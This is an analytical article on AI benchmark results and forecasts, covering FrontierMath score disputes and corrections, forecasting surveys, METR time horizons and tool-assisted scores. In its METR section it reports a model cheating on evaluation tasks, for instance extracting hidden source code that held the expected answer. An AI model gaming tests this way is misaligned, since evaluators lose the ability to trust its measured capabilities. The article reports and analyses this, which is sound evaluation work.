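Epoch AI built FrontierMath to be far harder than MATH. Expert mathematicians wrote original problems for it, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them unpublished so that models can't learn the answers in training. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate level to problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI published 12 of them as examples and tests models on the remaining 290 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 48 in Tier 4. A "FrontierMath score" without further detail usually means the score on Tiers 1 to 3.

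Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the test procedure. The model can reason in text and run Python programs, each for up to 30 seconds. It submits its answer as a short Python function, and a program checks what the function returns, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. Most answers are too large or complicated to guess. The model gets one submission per problem and no credit for its working. The harness forces it to submit after 660,000 tokens and ends the attempt at 1 million.

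Models could run code for all of Epoch AI's scores from this procedure, so the dispute about calculator use on MATH doesn't apply to them. People have instead argued about other parts of the set-up, starting with the first big jump in scores.

### OpenAI's 25% for o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. In the livestream, which BusinessGhana quotes, chief research officer Mark Chen said that every available model scored below 2% and that o3 had passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a very large inference budget. OpenAI's December results also included a lower o3 score of 10% or less, which got less attention.

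o3's FrontierMath score shocked Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who expected the model to "crush the IMO", according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post from early 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus seem to have expected the pace to continue. In February 2025, the median forecast of 15 of them for the best score at the end of the year was 65.7%, with half of the probability between 52% and 78.5%. The record at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, close to the median forecast of 40% in AI Digest's much larger survey.

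OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI published its own test on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). The released model scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). Luck with the questions can't explain this gap of 15 points, which is about four standard errors wide. A score near 25% on 180 problems has a standard error of about 3 points, and a score near 10% on 290 problems has one of about 2.

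OpenAI's staff and Epoch AI have between them offered four explanations. One is that the two tests used different models. Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed, cost and everyday use, according to Candid.Technology. Nobody outside OpenAI could check how much this affected the score, because the December version never went on sale.

The inference budget also differed, as Chen's remark shows. Until November 2025 Epoch AI's limit was about 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the present one. Raising the limit may not add much to scores by itself. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 scored 25% under the old limit and 29% with ten times as many tokens. It had hit the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so part of that gain was probably chance. Repeated attempts could add more, since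 GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once over 32 runs. A harness that could reliably pick out the right attempt would therefore score 17 points higher than a single run.

OpenAI may also have used a better harness. Code execution can't explain the whole difference, since Epoch AI's harness provides it too. The best evidence is the disputed 32% score for o3-mini, a smaller model, which was more than double Epoch AI's own result. o3-mini was publicly available, so an unreleased version is less likely to explain this gap, which suggests that harness and budget together can more than double a score.

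The fourth explanation is the problem set. OpenAI seems to have used the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, while Epoch AI used the 290 of February 2025. The earlier set was 25% Tier 1, 50% Tier 2 and 25% Tier 3. In the later set the shares were 20%, 40% and 40%, so it had more hard problems. If a model solves the same share of each tier in both sets, its two scores are related by

later score = 0.8 × earlier score + 0.2 × (share of Tier 3 solved)

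A model with 25% on the earlier set would score at least 20% on the later one, even if it solved nothing in Tier 3. The change in the mix of tiers therefore explains at most 5 of the 15 points, unless the new problems were also harder than the old ones within each tier. The other 10 or more points would then come from differences in the model version, the budget and the harness, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how much each contributed.

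### OpenAI's access to the problems

A month after the o3 announcement, Fortune (2025) reported "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems, owned them, and could see both the problems and their solutions. The contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI publicly without its permission, which came only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI admitted it should have done so more systematically. It was also finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

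One concern is that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, one of the two people behind the 2022 bet on MATH, said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, though The Decoder notes that the agreement was verbal.

The held-out problems allow a better test than a promise. If a model had learned the solutions, it should do better on the problems OpenAI can see than on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports both scores for GPT-5.4 Pro, a model from early 2026:

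| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Held out by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The two differences point in opposite directions, and Epoch AI found neither statistically significant. This is mild evidence against cheating with OpenAI's later models. It has little bearing on o3's 25% score, because Epoch AI was still preparing the held-out set a month after the announcement. Access could also help developers without training on the answers, for example by showing them which kinds of problem their models fail.

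### Human teams with internet access

In 2025 Epoch AI invited about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists to a competition at MIT. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. Unlike the students who tried MATH in 2021, they could use laptops, write code and search the web, but they could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team.

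The average team solved 19% of the problems, and most teams solved between 13% and 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 5 of the 23 problems, or 22%, and at least one team also solved each of those five. If a problem counts as solved when any team got it right, the human score rises to about 35%, but that gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one.

The competition had a larger share of hard problems than the full benchmark, with 70% in Tier 3 compared with 40%. Reweighting the results to match the full benchmark's mix of tiers raises the team average to about 30% and the any-team score to 52%. These figures are close to Epoch AI's estimate that humans would score 30% to 50% on the full benchmark. But in the only check available, the same method overestimates o4-mini's score on the full benchmark, predicting 37% when the model scored 19%. If it overestimates the human scores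 by the same factor, the correct figures would be about 15% and 27%.

The choice of estimate for the human score affects how to judge a forecast in the same analysis. The forecast was that AI systems would probably exceed the human score "unambiguously" by the end of the year if that score was 30% to 50%. The record of 40.7% fell in the middle of that range, so the forecast was a little early. On the lower estimate of 15% to 27%, AI systems had passed the human teams. Both estimates are uncertain because there were only 23 problems and each team had few specialists.

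Since the teams had code and the web, a model with both doesn't break the fairness condition in AI Digest's rules.

### From 6% to 98% on Tier 4

Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025. The best model that day, o4-mini, had solved 3 of the 48 problems, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. These are some of the leading scores since:

| Date | Model | Solved | Score |
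|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 3 of 48 | 6.25% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 9 of 48 | 19% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 41 | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 41 | 97.6% |

With so few problems, each additional solution adds 2 points, so chance matters a good deal. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one in OpenAI's web app with search and one in Epoch AI's own harness. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across the two. In scoring Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch AI marked three problems wrong because the connection to the model kept failing.

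The highest score, 97.6%, comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which says that the model "saturates" Tier 4, meaning that it scores so close to the maximum that the benchmark can hardly measure further progress. OpenAI's table lists each model's highest score at any effort setting, so these aren't typical results. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that on launch day the table's Tier 4 score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% (36 of 41 problems) to 78% (32 problems), then rose to 83% (34 problems) by the next evening. Astra's score didn't change during that time.

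Some mathematics problems remain hard for AI systems despite near-perfect marks on Tier 4. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems on 68 problems that no one had solved by August 2026, with a budget of $300 each and a computer to check the proofs. Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%.

### The correction of June 2026

The largest break in the Tier 4 series comes between March and June 2026, when Epoch AI replaced the problem set. Epoch AI estimated at FrontierMath's first release that 7% of the problems contained errors. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The new version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update corrected 12 Tier 4 problems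 and removed 7, leaving 43, two of them public.

Errors in a problem or its grader usually lower scores. One of the public examples was misstated, and several models had answered 281718171540, which is correct for the problem as written. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved a Tier 4 problem but received no credit because of a grader error.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) confirms that all models score higher on the new set, with similar rankings. If all 19 flawed problems were in the private set and GPT-5.4 Pro failed every one, it solved 18 of the 29 sound problems, or 62%. If it solved the corrected problems at the same rate, it would also score 62% on the new set, and the correction would account for about half of the rise from its original 38% to Claude Fable 5's 88%. If it solved all 12 corrected problems, it would score 73%, 15 points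 below Claude Fable 5. On these assumptions, the models improved by 15 to 26 points in three months, apart from the effect of the correction.

The correction also casts doubt on an apparent limit in the lower tiers. In October 2025 Epoch AI pooled well over 100 runs by many models and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It estimated that even unlimited further runs would keep that share below 70%, and that about 20% of the problems were sound but probably beyond the models' ability. The new version corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, so the share that needed no correction was also 57%. The two figures match partly by coincidence, because a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a flawed problem. Still, errors in the answer key probably explain much of the apparent limit.

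Epoch AI had also projected that the best score on the lower tiers would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June, but on the corrected problems. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on the original problems in March. If a third of those had fatal errors, a score of 70% on them may have been almost impossible.

### Forecasts for Tier 4

Two prediction markets, both with few traders, give dated forecasts for Tier 4. On 30 October 2025, Manifold's market on the best score by the end of the year gave a 50% chance to a result between 10% and 20%, and a 28% chance to one between 20% and 30%. If the probability was spread evenly within each range, the median was about 19%. The record on 21 December was 18.8%, according to Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*. The forecast was very accurate, but partly by luck. If Gemini 3 Pro had solved just one of the three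 problems on which its connection failed, the record would have been 20.8%, in the next range.

The forecast for the end of 2026 looks much worse. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave these probabilities in two copies from before the correction:

| Best score by 31 December 2026 | 23 February | 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 16% | 12% |
| 50% to 60% | 23% | 15% |
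| 60% to 70% | 26% | 30% |
| 70% to 80% | 22% | 27% |
| 80% to 90% | 9% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% |

The median forecast was about 64% in February and 68% in May. Four months later, OpenAI reported 97.6%. In both February and May, traders had given a 4% chance to the range that included this score.

But the May copy dates from two days before Epoch AI announced that about a third of the problems had fatal errors. The traders were forecasting scores on a test where 90% was almost impossible to reach. If none of the 19 flawed Tier 4 problems could have earned credit, a model as strong as Astra would have scored only about 60% on the old set, slightly below both medians. The traders may therefore have judged the models' progress fairly well and been wrong mainly about the benchmark.

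The market's rules don't make this allowance. If Epoch AI releases an updated set "with comparable difficulty", the new set decides the result. Eli Lifland, the forecaster from the 2021 contest, has the final say on whether the corrected set qualifies. Metaculus instead annulled the Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which asked for the best scores before September 2026, so forecasts for Tier 4 won't count. The question's page shows results for the other benchmarks.

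## How well surveys and expert panels forecast scores for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest's survey for 2025 was much larger than the prediction markets on FrontierMath Tier 4. Its 421 respondents forecast the best scores on five benchmarks about a year ahead, though every question was optional. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*) kept the survey open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and recruited people through X, a mailing list and their own networks.

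The respondents weren't typical of any wider group. According to Epoch AI, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

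### The forecasts for 2025

| Benchmark | Starting score (after o3) | Median forecast | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
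| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a system can score above 1.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact because errors in opposite directions happened to offset each other. OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. On the survey's leaderboard, 138 people had forecast before o3 and 275 after, and their combined median was 40%. If everyone had answered in January, the survey would have overestimated FrontierMath by about as much as it overestimated SWE-bench Verified.

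The later group's starting point of 24% was also high, because the organisers estimated it from OpenAI's own results. The final score came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 never scored above about 19%. An Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey also overestimated the final score. In May 2025 he expected the best score to end the year clearly above 50%, and he later thought he had read too much into o3's sudden jump.

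### Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

The survey's largest error was on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks in which a system must find and exploit weaknesses in software. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Some thought the tasks were very hard and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Many expected developers to withhold high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench might also be useful to criminals.

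The organisers had also told respondents that the record was 35%. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, but Binksmith and colleagues did not know this at the time. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, so the wrong baseline may account for up to half of the miss.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% on Cybench by solving 32 of the 39 tasks the company had set up. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, a market that matches the survey question, specifies the original 40 tasks. The missing task makes little difference, since the score on all 40 would have been 80% or 82.5%.

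SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. The median was 88%, slightly above the 87% of problems that at least one model tested by Epoch AI has ever solved. Respondents who expected fast progress argued, sensibly, that coding suits models trained to reason at length and that developers work hard to raise this score. Others pointed out that once scores on a benchmark start climbing steeply, they usually approach the maximum soon after.

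Confusion about the starting score may have contributed to the error here too. Some respondents reasoned from 55%, probably because the organisers didn't update the reference numbers until several weeks after the survey opened. Others could have started from o3's 71.7%, but Binksmith and colleagues later excluded that score because it gave o3 credit if any of five attempts worked. The best eligible score in December 2024 was 62%. Adding 16 points to 71.7% gives a forecast of about 88%, while adding them to 62% gives 78%, which is closer to the result.

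### Results that changed after the survey

Epoch AI first compared the OSWorld forecast with a top score of 66.3%, and later corrected that score to 72.6%. The correction doubled the forecasters' error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. It also meant that the top score was slightly above, rather than below, the 72.4% that human computer-science students had scored.

The benchmark's maintainers also altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. The 2024 and 2025 scores therefore come from substantially different tests, and nobody knows what the best system of December 2025 would have scored on the tasks respondents had in mind.

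The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, in which case the median forecast of 1.1 was too low. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks. They seem not to have checked whether such a score was possible, although the survey materials listed the maximums.

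### How good the intervals were

Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and between 127 and 149 people did so for each benchmark.

| Question | Intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |

Of the 684 benchmark intervals, about 81% contained the result, close to the ideal 80%. The OSWorld figure may still be based on the uncorrected result. All the intervals concern the same five results, so the evidence is weaker than the large number of intervals makes it look. One more surprise like Cybench would have noticeably lowered the 81%. Only about two in five of those who answered a benchmark question gave a usable interval, and they may have been the more careful forecasters.

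The same people were much worse at forecasting the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their intervals included it.

### What this group can show about other forecasters

The survey can't show how well AI researchers or the public would have done. People who follow AI Digest are likely to know recent benchmark scores and to expect fast progress. In a slow year, the same expectations could have produced large overestimates on every benchmark.

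It also doesn't show that forecasters have improved since 2021, because the Hypermind crowd had far fewer earlier MATH scores to extrapolate from. By late 2024, developers were reporting SWE-bench scores with nearly every new model, so respondents had a recent trend to extend.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will match human abilities, helped organise the survey. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be due to chance. This result gives little support for the suggestion in the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that accurate benchmark forecasts from people whose median date for human-level AI is 2030 would "naively" mean that the world is on track for that date.

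Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, if they consider benchmarks a poor measure of useful work. Eli Lifland expects human-level AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, does not. Both could still have forecast 2025 scores well, since a crucial difference between them, according to Epoch AI, is how well they think benchmarks measure useful work.

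### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started a three-year survey in 2025. Every month it asks AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers for forecasts about AI, and compares their answers with those of 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute chooses the experts, so the results depend less on who follows a newsletter.

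The experts disagree strongly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, find that about half of the total variation in the forecasts comes from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert's forecast is therefore a poor guide to what any particular expert believes.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasts again varied widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the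 median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The set had only 15 problems, so the forecast of 14% amounts to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. A model that could solve 20% of such problems on average would get five or more right about one time in six. The benchmark's problems also change over time, and the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher even if later models do worse on newer sets. A lucky score on any set therefore counts permanently, and forecasters should have allowed for that.

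The panel was forecasting the best score by a single model, which rose from one problem to five with GPT-5.2. A reader made a different objection in the comments, that the improvement seems modest when the earlier models' results are combined. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 raised the combined total from three to five. But this compares one model with four.

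The panel has also forecast when an AI system will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of predicting real events. The median superforecaster predicted 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many panelists thought an early win would mean little. The human score dates from 2024 and comes from different questions than the AI scores. Testers also try several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in these doubts, but they are reasonable. A forecaster can predict an early win because she thinks the benchmark is weak.

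### METR's time horizon

Percentage scores are of little use once the best systems score close to 100%. METR instead measures task length, which has no maximum. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

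METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which *p* is 0.5), and *β* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where *p* is 0.8, is always shorter. If *β* is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

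The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, which is usually much less. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. For example, METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

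### Forecasts of the horizon for 2026

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the public's median and close to the other two.

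These forecasts assumed that progress would slow down. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*)

where *H*₀ is the starting value. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 8.4 months to the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months. But AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had just shortened their own estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. At four months, the record would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

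The experts were even more cautious about when the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours. Their median date was 2030, while superforecasters gave 2028. Combined with the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, the 2030 date implies a doubling time of more than three years. These medians come from separate questions, so few experts may have held this exact combination of views, but the typical expert clearly expected progress to slow soon.

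Traders on prediction markets were also cautious at first. In December 2025, the odds on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) implied a median of about 9 hours for the best 50% horizon of any model released by the end of August. Traders saw a 4% chance of 24 hours or more. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

METR staff expected more, according to a trader who informally polled about a dozen of them for Manifold's *Best METR time horizons in 2026*. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours, which implies a median a little above 20 hours.

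AI Digest ran a second survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. One question was about the doubling time of METR's time horizon, calculated at the end of the year. Manifold has a market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* Its odds imply a median of about 3.9 months and a 5% chance of more than seven months. That median implies growth about twice as fast as the expert panel's forecast for 2026.

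### When the measurement is less certain than the forecast

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In June 2026 it met a further problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its usual harness. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

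| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. A forecast of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours, would have been too high under the first rule and far too low under the other two.

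The measured time horizons of older models can change too, even when the models stay the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had also affected its estimates.

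The doubling time of AI time horizons is safer to forecast than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between individuals, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would shift all the models' horizons together, so it would barely affect the doubling time.

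Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have needed less improvement than it appears to on the chart.

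METR published another update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers both the rapid improvement and the growing difficulty of measuring it. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some tasks, but that models were weaker where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

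The new tasks complicate the forecasts for the end of 2026. Under Manifold's rules for the doubling-time question, an updated task set counts only if it is a clear successor and its tasks are about as difficult as old tasks of the same length. Someone will have to decide whether open-ended tasks qualify.

People also disagree about whether the measure is worth forecasting. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, even an accurate forecast of METR's number could mislead someone who wanted to know how much work AI can take over.

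### Forecasters who scored themselves

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher now at METR, came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey. In a review of her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before OpenAI announced o3. She had also predicted revenue of $17 billion, just over half the actual figure.

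In January 2026 she published forecasts for the year. Her median for the best 50% time horizon was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. Doubling every six months would take it to about 19 hours by December, and doubling every four months to about 39. She knew that recent progress might be faster than the long-run trend, but she set her median only a little above the slower estimate.

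By early March she thought this forecast was much too low. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) cites the 12-hour time horizon estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, though the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had also solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She also doubted that METR could create tasks long enough to measure such a horizon, so the new forecast may be impossible to check.

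She also expected the best score on FrontierMath's lower tiers to reach about 80% by the end of 2026. The record passed that level in June, but it was measured on the corrected problems, so her forecast may have been more accurate than it looks.

Cotra also made forecasts for ten concrete tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five easier ones by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. She reviewed these forecasts on 13 August. From the easier list, AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel, but she found no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party. From the harder list, they had arguably produced mathematics good enough for a top journal, but perhaps couldn't write the paper.

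Cotra concluded in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities add up to five expected successes by the end of December, and three or four had happened after about 60% of the time had passed, which is roughly on schedule or slightly ahead. Her conclusion depends more on mathematics, where she was clearly too cautious, and on her impression that AI was close to completing the video tasks, than on this count.

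A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected the time horizon on large, easy-to-check programming tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he puts the figure at about 20 times and considers well over 100 plausible. He had also expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expects it to be faster.

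Another forecast proved too low within months. *Think Fast*, a study of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, used data up to April 2026 to predict that their 50% horizon on such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's model, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even its lower end is about twice the 7 minutes predicted for 2028.

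## Scores with and without tools in 2025 and 2026

When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported some scores with tools and some without. According to the newsletter AI News, o4-mini scored 92.7% without tools on AIME 2025, the 2025 edition of a US math competition exam. OpenAI reported that the model scored 99.5% on it with a Python interpreter. On Humanity's Last Exam, o4-mini scored 14.28% without tools and 17.70% with Python and web browsing, according to AI News.

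The table lists these two pairs of scores alongside two from earlier sections. The last column shows the share of failures that tools removed. For example, raising a score from 60% to 80% removes half of the failures.

| Model and benchmark | Tools added | Without (%) | With (%) | Gain (points) | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, AIME 2025 | Python | 92.7 | 99.5 | 6.8 | 93% |
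| o4-mini, Humanity's Last Exam | Python and web browsing | 14.3 | 17.7 | 3.4 | 4% |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter, MATH | Python | 60.8 | 69.7 | 8.9 | 23% |
| GPT-5 Pro, FrontierMath Tier 4 | Web search | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 0% |

None of these pairs fully isolates the effect of tool access. A model that runs programs or reads web pages may also use more tokens per problem, which can raise its score by itself. GPT-5 Pro's two runs also used different harnesses, and the model could still run Python in the run without search.

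OpenAI also reported that o4-mini scored 100% on AIME with Python, counting only the most common of eight answers to each problem. The gap between that score and 92.7% reflects both Python and voting.

### Why the gains differ

Tools closed much more of o4-mini's gap to a perfect score on AIME than on Humanity's Last Exam, although the gain in points was only twice as large. Without tools, o4-mini scored 92.7% on AIME, and Python added almost all of the remaining 7.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added 3.4 of the nearly 86 points remaining.

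A Python interpreter is unusually useful on AIME because a program can often try every possible answer. OpenAI wrote that a computer "meaningfully reduces the difficulty of the AIME exam" and warned against comparing the 99.5% with scores of models without tools. The argument for a no-calculator rule on MATH is similar. AIME's two papers each year have only 30 problems in total, so o4-mini's average number of mistakes fell from about 2.2 to 0.15 with Python, and the 93% reduction in errors amounts to about two problems.

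Models often fail questions on Humanity's Last Exam because they lack specialist knowledge or don't see how to approach the question, and a code interpreter supplies neither the knowledge nor the approach. Tier 4 FrontierMath problems require research-level mathematical ideas. GPT-5 Pro solved the same number of them with search as without, but not all the same ones. Search may have helped it solve one or two problems while it missed as many others through bad luck, but one run with search and one without are too few to tell.

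Tools can also lower a score when a model uses them badly, as an early OpenAI model did with programs in 2022. By 2025 this was probably less common on simple mathematics, because developers had trained their models to write code. A model can still waste its budget on a program that searches the wrong cases.

### Web search and leaked answers

Web search can raise a score in two ways. The model may find a fact it needs, such as a theorem or the melting point of a compound, and work out the answer from it. Or it may find the benchmark question itself, along with its answer.

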